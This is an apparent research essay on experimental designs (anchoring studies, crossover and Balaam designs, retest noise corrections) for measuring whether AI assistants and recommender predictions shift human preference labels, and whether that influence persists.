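*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments with users of the film site MovieLens. In one, users re-rated films they had rated before. They were highly consistent when the site showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move the same way. Some users even switched between negative and positive ratings, according to *Good ratings gone bad*, a National Science Foundation release carried by Innovations Report. In another experiment,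 users rated films for the first time, and some saw skewed predictions while a control group saw only accurate ones. People tended to rate toward the prediction in both cases, even though they expressed dissatisfaction with the system when its predictions were inaccurate.

Someone who rates a film again may not remember it well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by collecting ratings right after people had watched or read something. An earlier version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the details of the three experiments.

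In the first experiment, 206 people watched a sitcom episode they hadn't seen before and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. A control group saw no prediction and gave it 3.22 on average. The researchers told others that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5, but both numbers were made up. People who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78 on average, and those who saw the high one gave it 3.48. The gap was similar when people saw the number only after the episode, so the number probably affected how they arrived at a rating rather than how they experienced the show. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

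The second experiment shows how the simple test can fail. Its 197 participants watched shows chosen by a working recommender system. One group saw the system's real prediction, two groups saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and a control group saw nothing. The outcome was each person's rating minus the real prediction:

| Prediction on display | Average rating minus real prediction |
|---|---|
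| Raised by 1.5 stars | +0.40 |
| Real prediction | +0.13 |
| None | +0.14 |
| Lowered by 1.5 stars | −0.12 |

Ratings differed by 0.52 stars between the raised and lowered predictions. This difference was clearly significant, whereas the differences between each altered prediction and the real one were only marginally significant. Ratings with the real prediction and with no prediction differed by 0.01 stars, so a researcher who had compared only those two conditions might have concluded that predictions don't affect ratings.

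Testing a single direction could also mislead, because whether a study detected an influence could depend on the direction and the show. In the first experiment, the low prediction had a significant effect compared with no prediction, but the high one did not. Among the 102 people in the second experiment who happened to watch the same comedy, raising the prediction had a significant effect compared with showing the real one, but lowering it did not.

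In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had left unchanged or shifted by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars in either direction. Each star of shift moved ratings by an average of 0.35 stars. The correlation between the shift and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. The negative values may be noise, but they could also come from people who reacted against the predictions, which would violate the monotonicity assumption that Goldin and Reck's method requires.

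In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and coauthors tried seven ways of displaying a prediction, and none removed the pull toward the predicted value.

These results are compatible with people having tastes of their own. In the joke experiment, a prediction that was a full star too high moved the average rating by only about a third of a star. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) offers more direct evidence of such tastes. MovieLens asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen, and these guesses predicted their later ratings better than the site's recommender did. The site displays its own predictions next to films, which should have given the recommender an advantage by drawing later ratings toward its predictions. Members may also have tried to stay consistent with their guesses, which would favor the guesses. Still, the result is hard to explain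 if people have no tastes in film until a system suggests them.

Star ratings also require people to turn their enjoyment into a number, which choosing between two job replies does not. A person may be sure that they enjoyed a show but unsure whether that means 3 stars or 4, and they can go with the number on the screen without liking the show any more or less. The recommender experiments show that a suggestion can change reports of taste, but the effect may not be the same size for choices between responses.

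### Were the suggestions simply good?

The labelers in Schroeder and colleagues' study may have accepted GPT-4's suggestions because the suggestions were right. An unassisted labeler has to check each quotation against 20 tags and may easily overlook one that fits. If the suggestions were right, the assisted labels are better, and GPT-4's F1 of 0.47 reflects the crowd's omissions as much as the model's errors. This explanation has some support, since GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unassisted crowd. But both models may also apply the tags in a similar way that differs from the crowd's.

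This reply fails for the recommender experiments because the researchers chose the size and direction of the shifts themselves, so the shifts contained no information about how much anyone would like a show or a joke. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, told Emory Business, in *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, that the bias persists even when the recommendations are "completely made up and random". People will also accept bad suggestions when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of a factual labeling task, labelers who thought well of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected.

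Schroeder and colleagues' data come close to showing whether assistance pulls labelers' tags toward the assistant's. Labelers saw tags from either GPT-4 or Llama, and in both groups the final labels gave the model they had seen an F1 of 0.79. A single set of labels could match both models that well, so these scores alone don't show that the two models pulled labels in different directions. For example, if each model suggested 100 tags and they had 62 in common, labelers who accepted those 62 and 17 more from each model would give both an F1 of about 0.81. Scoring the Llama-assisted labels against GPT-4's tags, and the GPT-4-assisted labels against Llama's, would help to show whether labelers had followed the particular model they saw.

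An additional group of labelers would test more clearly whether people accept GPT-4's tags because the tags are good. For a random selection of quotations, researchers could replace one of GPT-4's tags with a plausible alternative it had not suggested, such as a tag that only one or two of the five unassisted labelers had applied. If labelers accepted the substitutes as readily as the originals, the quality of GPT-4's suggestions could not explain why they followed them. If they mostly rejected the substitutes, quality would be a much stronger explanation.

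For pairwise labels, the deciding group is the one whose assistant presents the same facts but favors the other response. Suppose 50% choose the blunt reply alone and 70% do with an assistant that favors it:

| What moved the labels | Alone | Assistant favors blunt reply | Same facts, assistant favors warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| The side the assistant favored | 50% | 70% | 30% |
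| Both, equally | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The simple test produces only the first two columns of percentages, which are identical in every row.

Such a group can be hard to build. If one of two programs crashes, no honest assistant can disclose the crash and still make a good case for that program. The method therefore suits pairs on which unassisted labelers are closely divided, such as the job replies. Even then, one critique may be better written than the other. Researchers could ask people who take no other part in the study to rate the critiques, then discard pairs whose critiques differ greatly in quality.

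As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to randomize which side an AI critique favors in pairwise preference labeling. The nearest is *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which 336 people discussed US defense spending with a chatbot. Every version of the chatbot gave the same accurate facts, but some appealed to pacifist values and others to fiscal conservatism. Participants who shared the values their chatbot appealed to shifted in the intended direction, and those whose values clashed with the appeal tended to shift the opposite way. If labelers react like this, the average steering could be close to zero even though the assistant changes many individual labels. Researchers could check by recording labelers' relevant values in a separate session beforehand, then estimating the steering separately for those whose values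 match the assistant's appeal and those whose values clash with it.

The form of the assistance probably matters too. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used moral dilemmas and found that an AI's answers had little influence when given without reasons, but answers with reasons produced about as much conformity as a human majority did. Suggestions without reasons were enough to move Schroeder and colleagues' labelers, perhaps because people care less about how to tag a stranger's remark than about a moral choice. In the moral-dilemma study, people who faced a human majority answered differently in public and in private, which is a sign of compliance. Those who read the AI's reasons were more satisfied with their answers than the other groups. That fits persuasion better than compliance, although a ready-made justification could also make people more comfortable with an answer they had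 adopted without being persuaded.

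## In what order should labelers work with and without assistance?

Most of the labeling experiments described so far put each labeler in a single condition. Researchers call this a parallel or between-subjects design, and its main weakness is that labelers differ. Some people like blunt replies almost regardless of the prompt. If chance puts more of them in the assisted group, an assistant that favors blunt replies will look more influential than it is. In a crossover design, every labeler works both with and without assistance, in a randomly assigned order, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. The risk is that working with the assistant changes how someone labels afterward.

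Suppose each labeler in a crossover judges one block of pairs with assistance and one without, and the outcome is the share of labels that match the reply the assistant favors. In the unassisted block, the researchers record which reply the assistant would have favored but don't show it to the labeler. If ρ is the correlation between a labeler's two shares, the crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a parallel design for the same precision. That is half as many with no correlation and a fifth as many with a correlation of 0.6. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that the halving comes from treating everyone twice, and the rest of the reduction comes from the similarity of one person's results. The halving doesn't reduce the total number of labels, because each person does twice the work.

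Crossover trials are common in medicine. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a guideline for reporting such trials, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) consider them most appropriate for stable conditions and for treatments with short-lived, reversible effects, such as pain relief. They are unsuitable when the treatment can cure the patient, because a cured patient has nothing left to treat in the second period. Assistance can also have a lasting effect, since a labeler who has learned the official rule on unemployment benefits can't go back to judging the job replies without knowing it.

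### Averaging the two orders

The simplest crossover has two periods and two orders. Let u be the share of unassisted labels that match the assistant's side in the first period, and let t be the effect of assistance. Let p be the period effect, meaning any change between periods that would have happened anyway, for example because labelers get tired. Let c now stand for carryover from assisted work into later unassisted work.

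| Order | First period | Second period | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, then unassisted | u + t | u + p + c | t − p − c |
| Unassisted, then assisted | u | u + p + t | t + p |

Averaging the differences in the last column cancels the period effect, but it doesn't cancel the carryover:

[(t − p − c) + (t + p)] / 2 = t − c/2

Suppose labelers match the assistant's side 50% of the time without assistance (u), assistance adds 12 points (t), working in the second period subtracts 4 (p), and earlier assistance adds 6 to later unassisted work (c). Labelers who start with the assistant match its side 62% of the time, then 52% without it, a difference of 10 points. Labelers who start without it match its side 50% of the time, then 58% with it, a difference of 8. The two differences average 9 points, which is less than the true effect of 12.

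The error grows as more of the assistant's influence persists. If all of it persisted, c would equal t and the crossover estimate would be only half of the effect. If two assistants were equally persuasive while in use, the one that also changed people's later judgments would appear weaker.

Researchers studying construction want to measure the carryover from assisted to unassisted work, which developers testing whether assistance helps treat as a nuisance. Carryover shows that labelers still judge differently when they have no recommendation to comply with. Learning and revelation can also have lasting effects, so researchers still have to give everyone the same facts and randomize which side the assistant favors in the first period. They then check whether labelers who later work alone lean toward the side their own assistant favored.

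### Why two orders can't isolate carryover

The two orders appear at first to provide enough information to estimate c. Each labeler does one assisted and one unassisted block, so the two groups' totals should differ only by the carryover. In the example, the totals are 62 + 52 = 114 and 50 + 58 = 108, which differ by 6 points, the correct value of c.

This calculation assumes that assistance has the same effect in both periods. The same four percentages (62, 52, 50 and 58) would also arise if nothing carried over, unassisted shares rose by 2 points between periods, and assistance added 12 points in the first period but only 6 in the second, perhaps because labelers' views had become more settled. The crossover's 9 points would then be exactly the average effect of assistance, whereas in the original example they were 3 points too low. More generally, Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled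 analysis of crossover designs*, prove that without further assumptions, no unbiased estimate of carryover exists for a two-order crossover.

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed testing for carryover before deciding how to analyze the data. If the test found carryover, researchers would compare the two groups using only the first period. Otherwise, they would use both periods. Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that this two-stage procedure is seriously flawed.

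The carryover test and the first-period comparison share data. If the assisted-first group happens to include many people who already lean toward the assistant's side, its first-period share and its total will both be too high. The high total makes researchers more likely to find carryover and therefore to rely on the first-period comparison, which the same imbalance has distorted. Suppose there is no carryover and assistance has no effect, researchers test for carryover at the 10% level, and each labeler's two results are almost perfectly correlated. In about 5% of studies, researchers will wrongly find carryover and then wrongly find an effect in the first-period comparison. In the 90% of studies where they find no carryover, the usual analysis will be wrong 5% of the time, which adds another 4.5%. The overall false positive rate is therefore about 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%.

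The test also has little power because it compares different people, losing the main advantage of a crossover. Dwan and colleagues advise against it and ask researchers to explain in advance why any carryover should be negligible. More than thirty years after Freeman's paper, Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, was still warning statisticians not to use the two-stage procedure. Assuming negligible carryover may be reasonable in a trial of a painkiller with a short-lived effect, but in a study of preference construction, carryover is the effect under investigation.

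### Adding labelers who never switch

The solution is to include labelers who stay in one condition throughout. In 1968 L. N. Balaam described a design with four orders, the two above plus assisted–assisted and unassisted–unassisted. The table continues the example and shows the results expected under each explanation. The figures for labelers who have the assistant in both periods are based on the assumption that 3 points carry over into later assisted work.

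| Order | First period | Second period, if influence carries over | Second period, if assistance weakens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, then assisted | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Assisted, then unassisted | 62% | 52% | 52% |
| Unassisted, then assisted | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Unassisted, then unassisted | 50% | 46% | 52% |

Comparison with labelers who never have an assistant distinguishes the explanations. Carryover is the difference in second-period share between these labelers and those who have just lost the assistant. It is 52 − 46 = 6 points if the influence carries over and 52 − 52 = 0 if it doesn't. Both groups work alone in the same period, so neither tiredness nor a change in the strength of the assistance can produce the difference. Jiang and Ding show that the four orders are enough to identify all the treatment and carryover effects without assuming that any of them stay constant.

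The comparison is again between different people, so the number of labelers matters. If each labeler judges a whole block of pairs and the labelers' shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need about 44 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point carryover. If each labeler judges only one pair, researchers need about 1,090 people per group.

Longer experiments can estimate carryover with fewer people. *Four Period Crossover Designs* (Reed, 2012) shows how to do this with orders such as assisted–unassisted–unassisted–assisted and the same order with the conditions swapped. However, Reed's formulas assume that the carryover from assisted work is the same whatever comes next. Penn State's course notes, *Higher-order Carryover Effects*, call this simple carryover, and call carryover complex when it depends on the next condition. Complex carryover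 seems more realistic for labeling, because a past comment about planning might affect someone who is now working alone but have little additional effect when a new comment is on the screen. Balaam's design lets researchers measure the two cases separately.

### Repeated exposure

People may also change how they use an assistant as they get to know it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. An AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and one person checked the data it extracted. Every trial gave at least some people repeated assistance, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of assistance changed with exposure or persisted after the assistance was removed. Of the 189 trials that randomized by decision-maker, 65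 used a crossover design.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating four effects, which correspond to comparisons between the second-period results in Balaam's design:

| Effect | Comparison | In the carryover example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted, compared with never assisted | 61 − 46 = 15 points |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time, compared with never assisted | 58 − 46 = 12 points |
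| Habituation | Always assisted, compared with assisted for the first time | 61 − 58 = 3 points |
| Skilling | Assistance just removed, compared with never assisted | 52 − 46 = 6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and a developer who plans to give labelers an assistant permanently needs to know it. The skilling effect is the carryover in the algebra of the earlier sections. Wang and Baiocchi chose the name because they were mainly concerned with medical decisions, where losing an assistant may reveal that a doctor's skills have improved or declined. Preferring one of two competent job replies is not a skill that labelers can gain or lose, so the sign of the effect shows only whether they moved toward the assistant's side or away from it.

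They also warn against mixing assisted and unassisted items at random for each person, which 46 of the trials did. In one of their models, assistance immediately raises agreement with the algorithm, say by 20 points, and constant exposure eventually adds more, say another 20. People who always have the assistant end up agreeing with it 40 points more often than people who never do. If each person has it for a random half of the items, they build up only half of the later increase, and the experiment finds an effect of about 30 points, even though exposure doesn't change unassisted decisions in this model.

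Their preferred design, the stepped double wedge, divides the experiment into several periods. Some people always have assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. The staggered stops are particularly useful for labeling because researchers can see whether carryover is larger after four blocks of assistance than after one. The drawback is statistical noise. In simulations where reliance on the algorithm grew over time, this design needed more than about 175 participants to have a smaller overall error than mixing items when long exposure added 20 points of agreement, and more than about 3,700 when it added 5. Mixing items can therefore be the better choice for a small study of the global effect, but it offers no straightforward way to estimate carryover.

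With only two periods, the stepped double wedge is the same as Balaam's design. Under Wang and Baiocchi's allocation formula, about 62 of 200 labelers would never have assistance, 51 would have it in both periods, 51 only in the second, and 36 only in the first. This allocation is a compromise between all four effects, and it puts too few labelers in the group that loses assistance, which matters most for a study of construction. Assigning 100 labelers to lose assistance and 100 never to have it would reduce the standard error of the carryover estimate by about a third, but the study could no longer measure habituation.

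Their framework assumes that the algorithm stays fixed and recommends a single decision. An assistant that writes a new critique for each labeler doesn't fit this description, so researchers should write or generate the critiques beforehand and show the same ones to everyone in a condition. The framework also assumes that participants don't influence one another, which may be false if labelers discuss difficult pairs in a shared chat.

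### Breaks between periods and rotation of items

Medical researchers often leave a gap between periods, called a washout, so that the first treatment can wear off. One trial that Dwan and colleagues quote used two weeks because this was at least five half-lives of either drug, after which about 3% or less remains in the body. Preferences have no known half-life, so researchers can't set the length of a washout for labelers in the same way. Jiang and Ding note that carryover can survive a washout when people learn or adapt. For example, a labeler who has come to value planning may still value it a month later.

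In a study of construction, the length of the gap between assisted and unassisted work determines what the researchers are measuring. After five minutes, labelers may still have the assistant's comment in mind, while after a month, any remaining difference is more likely to reflect a lasting change. A long gap would miss construction that fades within a day. Researchers could randomize the length of the gap to find out how quickly the influence fades, provided that labelers don't use a similar assistant in their normal work during the gap.

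If labelers judge the same pairs in both periods, they may repeat an answer because they remember giving it. If they judge different pairs, one set may happen to contain more pairs in which the assistant's side is the obvious choice. To balance out this difference, researchers divide the pairs into two sets, X and Y, and rotate them. Among the labelers assigned to each order, half judge X first and half judge Y first, so each pair appears equally often in each condition and period.

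Including both repeated and new pairs in the second period can also show what carried over. Suppose people who used the assistant earlier choose the response it favors more often than never-assisted people do, by 10 percentage points on repeated pairs and 4 on new ones. The 4-point difference on new pairs suggests a general change, such as giving more weight to planning. The additional 6 points on repeated pairs are specific to pairs they had seen with the assistant, and could come from remembering either its comments or their own answers. The never-assisted group has to see the same mix of repeated and new pairs, because familiarity alone could affect people's choices.

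### A crossover with a judgment before and after the AI's answer

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) used a two-order crossover to study labels for knee X-rays. They enrolled 68 Hungarian high school students with no medical training and randomly assigned 34 to each order. In two sessions 28 days apart, the students judged whether each knee in the same set of 50 images had osteoarthritis. The assistant was an image classifier whose output differed from the dataset's labels on 15 of the 50 images. The researchers chose this error rate so that students would receive both good and bad advice.

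In the assisted session, the students marked the features they could see, made a diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw the classifier's answer, its stated confidence and a heatmap, and gave a final diagnosis. The 51 students who completed both sessions made 2,550 pairs of judgments and changed their diagnosis in 243, or about 10%. According to the dataset's labels, 184 changes were from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong.

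Recording each labeler's judgment before and after the assistance shows whose labels changed, which a comparison between groups can't show. The changes also happen within seconds, so they can't be due to differences between sessions. For the job replies, researchers would know that a particular labeler chose the warm reply, read the comment and switched to the blunt one.

A labeler who switches after reading the assistant's comment might have switched without it, just from looking at the replies again, so some trials should offer only a second look. Making an initial judgment may also change how people respond to the assistant. Baltay and colleagues note that designers of AI tools sometimes require an initial judgment to keep users engaged. Someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, or being asked twice may suggest that a change is expected. Researchers could check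 for these effects by asking a random half of labelers for an initial judgment and comparing the two halves' final labels.

Baltay and colleagues scored the labels in two ways and found a period effect with only one of them. When they used a panel of radiologists as the reference standard, which left 27 images with a clear answer, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 24% lower in the second session, equivalent to a fall from 80% to about 75% correct. When they used the dataset's own labels for all 50 images, they detected no difference between sessions. The two orders were nearly balanced, since 27 of the students who finished had started without the AI and 24 with it, so a 5-point decline would have biased the estimated effect of assistance by only about 0.3 points.

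They tested for carryover by checking whether the effect of assistance differed between sessions, which in a two-order crossover is the same as comparing the groups' totals. The result was not significant (p = .554), but even a significant result could have meant that assistance was more effective in one session than in the other, rather than carryover.

More importantly, the test could have missed carryover larger than the benefit of assistance itself. Assistance raised accuracy by 4.9 points under the dataset's labels, and the effect sizes that Baltay and colleagues report imply that students' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 points, with almost no correlation between sessions. The standard error of the carryover estimate would then be about 3.4 points, and carryover would have had to be at least 9 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Scoring by the radiologists'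 answers was even less precise.

Since a crossover estimates t − c/2, a result of 4.9 points is compatible with various combinations of effect and carryover:

| Share of the effect that persists | Effect of assistance | Carryover | Chance of detecting the carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 points | 0 | – |
| Half | 6.5 points | 3.3 points | 16% |
| All | 9.8 points | 9.8 points | 83% |

The null result is therefore reasonable evidence that the effect on accuracy did not persist in full for a month, but it is very weak evidence about whether half of it did. The initial diagnoses provide some additional evidence against a lasting effect, because they were as accurate as those in the unassisted session (60.4% in both cases), and lasting gains from assistance would have tended to raise accuracy in the unassisted session. But the checklist of features could have raised the accuracy of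 the initial diagnoses by a similar amount and hidden the difference.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the students had adopted the classifier's views. If students working alone a month later were 10 points more likely to give the classifier's answer on each image, their accuracy would rise by 10 points on the 35 images the classifier labeled correctly and fall by 10 points on the other 15, for a net gain of only 4 points. The study would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting a change that small.

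A better test would score the labels by agreement with the classifier. In the second session, 24 students worked alone, having seen the classifier's answers to the same images a month before. The other 27 gave an initial diagnosis of each image before seeing the classifier's answer to it for the first time. If the 24 agreed with the classifier more often than the 27 did in their initial diagnoses, some of the classifier's influence probably lasted. The 27 are an imperfect substitute for a group that never had assistance, because they also used the checklist and had already seen the classifier's answers to earlier images in that session.

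## What happens to preferences when assistance is removed?

Carryover is an average, so it doesn't show what happened to any one labeler's preference. Suppose someone working alone chooses the warm job reply, then chooses the blunt one after an assistant comments in its favor. A month later, researchers ask them to judge the same pair again without the assistant. Choosing the blunt reply again suggests that the assistant's influence has lasted, and going back to the warm one suggests that it has gone. But people also change their answers when they have never had an assistant, and they sometimes repeat an answer only because they remember giving it.

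### Three labels from each person

In a full retest design, all labelers first compare a blunt reply and a warm reply without an assistant. Researchers then randomly assign a third of them to an assistant that favors the blunt reply, a third to one that presents the same facts but favors the warm reply, and a third to no assistant. Everyone judges the pair again under those conditions, then once more without an assistant after a delay.

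Labelers who revert to their initial answer may only have been complying with the assistant, or they may have forgotten a fact they learned from it. A constructed preference can fade too, so reversion doesn't prove that the assisted label was insincere.

The length of the delay helps separate these explanations. Compliance should stop as soon as the assistant is gone, whereas forgetting usually takes longer. Suppose 70% of labelers choose the blunt reply when the assistant favors it, and 50% of never-assisted labelers do. If the 70% falls to 50% within five minutes of removing the assistant, compliance is the more likely explanation. If it is still 68% after five minutes and reaches 50% only after a month, labelers probably forgot the comment or lost the preference. Asking them at the end whether they remember the rule on benefits would help distinguish forgetting from a lost preference.

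A preference that persists after assistance is removed is also hard to interpret. It could reflect learning, revelation or construction, or labelers may be repeating their most recent answer to look consistent. Because both assisted groups receive the same facts, those facts can't explain a lasting difference between the groups, but the wish to look consistent still could.

New pairs reduce that problem, but they can reveal only a general change in how someone judges. Someone who came to prefer the blunt reply for a reason specific to this case, such as the six years already spent at the firm, might judge every new pair as they would have before. So a retest needs repeated pairs too.

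### How much disagreement is only noise?

Labelers misclick, misread and lose concentration. Suppose someone has a settled preference between two replies, but each label independently has probability e of recording the other reply. Two of their labels disagree if exactly one of them is an error:

P(disagree) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

If e is 10%, 18% of repeated labels will disagree although nobody has changed their mind. Only disagreement above 18% then needs another explanation. The formula also works in reverse. If d is the disagreement rate among never-assisted labelers, the error rate is:

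e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For d = 0.18, this gives e = 0.10. Now suppose that 26% of assisted labelers give a different answer at the retest than they gave at first. Subtracting 18% from 26% slightly understates how many changed their preference, because errors hide some of the changes. If D is the disagreement rate among assisted labelers, the share whose preference changed is:

(D − d) / (1 − 2d) = (0.26 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36) = 12.5%

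With 500 labelers in each group, each judging one pair, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 20%. The 12.5% includes changes in both directions, so researchers also have to check whether labelers moved toward the assistant's side.

This correction assumes, among other things, that errors are independent, which fails when people remember their answers. If half of the never-assisted labelers repeated their earlier answers, their disagreement rate would fall from 18% to 9% and the formula would give an e of less than 5%. Memory is also likely to affect the groups differently, because a never-assisted labeler who has chosen the warm reply twice has a clear answer to repeat, while a labeler who switched has given both answers.

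Another assumption is that never-assisted labelers keep the same preference throughout, which can be checked using their three labels. If errors cause all the disagreement, the first and last labels should disagree as often as the first and second. If preferences are drifting, the first and last should disagree more often. Converse used similar reasoning when he inferred from three waves of interviews that many people were answering at random.

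The correction fails for non-attitudes. Labelers who toss a coin disagree with themselves 50% of the time, so 1 − 2d is zero and the formula is undefined.

### How often do labelers contradict themselves?

Most preference datasets can't supply a baseline because the same person rarely rates the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come closer. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and some people scored the same response more than once. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for similar items that one person had rated, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

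By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so its figure is not a clean retest rate. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt deserved a higher harm rating. In the other three pairs, which had the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Some of that variation could be due to differences in wording.

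These rates are good evidence that unassisted judgments can be unstable, but researchers can't use them in the formula for pairwise labels. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day may still rank the responses in the same order, while a 5-point change can reverse a choice between two responses with close scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The ratings differed by 35 points on average, but the researchers drew these cases from the 136 they had already found to be inconsistent, so all had a gap of at least 15 points. The 44 cases therefore can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical material.

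The researchers classified the cases by reading their content, labeling 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They counted the inconsistent ratings of a greeting, mentioned earlier, as non-attitudes. One person rated a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and the researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. This is plausible, but the person may have been distracted the second time. The finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude largely follows from the classification rule. To show construction, an experimenter would have to draw some people's attention to balance and others' to evasiveness, then see whether the ratings shifted accordingly.

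The assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions may also be wrong. In PluriHarms, people with above-average inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful than more consistent people did, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, a retest of the job replies should allow for different error rates among people who prefer the warm reply and people who prefer the blunt one. Three labels from each never-assisted person are just enough to estimate the two rates separately.

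### Labelers who switched are not a random sample

Researchers can appear to find a lasting effect where there was none if they analyze a retest in the obvious way, by counting how many of the labelers who switched to the assistant's side stayed there.

Suppose 1,000 labelers choose between a warm reply and a blunt one. Half prefer each reply, each labeler chooses wrongly 10% of the time, and the assistant influences no one. At first, 500 choose the warm reply, 450 because they prefer it and 50 by mistake. When these 500 judge the pair again with the assistant, 90 choose the blunt reply, including 45 of the 450 by mistake and 45 of the 50 because they preferred it all along. At a retest without the assistant, half of those 90 choose the blunt reply, compared with 11% of the 410 who stayed with the warm one. The assistant therefore appears to have persuaded 90 people, half of whom remained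 persuaded after it was removed.

The same problem affected more than fifty years of research on whether making a choice changes what people like. In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank them all again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, which is called spreading. Psychologists took this to mean that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that spreading can occur even when preferences don't change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and their choice provides more information about what they like. If someone ranks one picture above another but then chooses the lower one, they probably never liked the higher one as much as the ranking implied,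 so their next ranking is likely to move toward the choice.

In one experiment, four-year-olds who had rated three stickers equally chose between two of them, then between the rejected sticker and the third. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But the result could also be explained by a slight preference order that each child had from the start. Of the six possible orders of stickers A, B and C, three put A above B, and in two of those three C is also above B. A child who has chosen A over B should therefore choose B over C only about a third of the time, without any change of preference.

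To separate the two effects, Chen and Risen changed the order of events. Some participants ranked 15 art prints, chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all 15 again. Others completed both rankings before making that choice, so it couldn't have caused any movement between their rankings. With 80 participants, the total movement was 2.20 places when the choice came between the rankings and 1.75 when it came after them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen guaranteed 100 participants the print they chose. The figures were 1.94 and 0.94, so choosing may have had a real effect (p = .06), but about half of the movement was still an artifact.

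Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind this criticism is incorrect as stated, although a version holds in a special case. They also point out that spreading occurs when people choose blindly, so that the choice can't reveal what they like. These points, along with experiments that secretly swap what people chose, are good reasons to think that choosing sometimes changes preferences. The control is still needed, because Chen and Risen observed spreading before the choice in both of their experiments. Both effects can be real, as in the title of a later study, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014).

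For labeling, the equivalent control group gives two unassisted labels before seeing the assistant. Researchers can find the people in each group who chose the warm reply at first and the blunt reply with assistance, and compare the groups on their other unassisted label. In the example with no real influence, 50% of these apparent switchers would choose the blunt reply in either order. If the figure were 65% when that other label came after assistance and 50% when it came before, the 15-point difference would be evidence of a lasting effect.

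This comparison works only if the extra unassisted label doesn't change how people respond to the assistant. Chen and Risen checked the corresponding assumption and found that 30% of participants in one order and 28% in the other chose the print they had initially ranked lower. They also told participants that the second ranking was not a memory test and to go by what they liked at that moment. The same instruction would be useful for labelers. Researchers who only want the average effect can avoid the artifact more simply by comparing everyone in the randomized groups, whether or not they switched.

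### AI errors that outlasted the AI

The best evidence of what remains after people lose an AI assistant comes from a visual task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of 2,500 dark and light cells by judging only which color was more common. Some participants saw a simulated AI's diagnosis above each image. It was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

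In the second experiment, 199 people then classified 25 more images without the AI. While the AI was available, its users misclassified 35% of the 40/60 images, compared with 6% for people working alone. After it was removed, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5%. Nearly half of the AI's effect therefore remained, and because no two images were identical, people could not have been repeating remembered answers. The later images also included some with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which neither group had seen before and which had no correct answer. People who had used the AI were more likely to classify these in the direction of its earlier mistakes.

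Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the design with 86 medical students, half of whom began with the AI. The table compares people whose AI assistance had just been removed with people who had not yet used the AI or never did.

| Participants | Errors on 40/60 images after AI (without earlier AI) | Equal images classified the AI's way after AI (without earlier AI) |
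|---|---|---|
| 199 people online, 2023 | 18% (5%) | 58% (43%) |
| 197 people online, 2023 | 33% (7%) | 74% (53%) |
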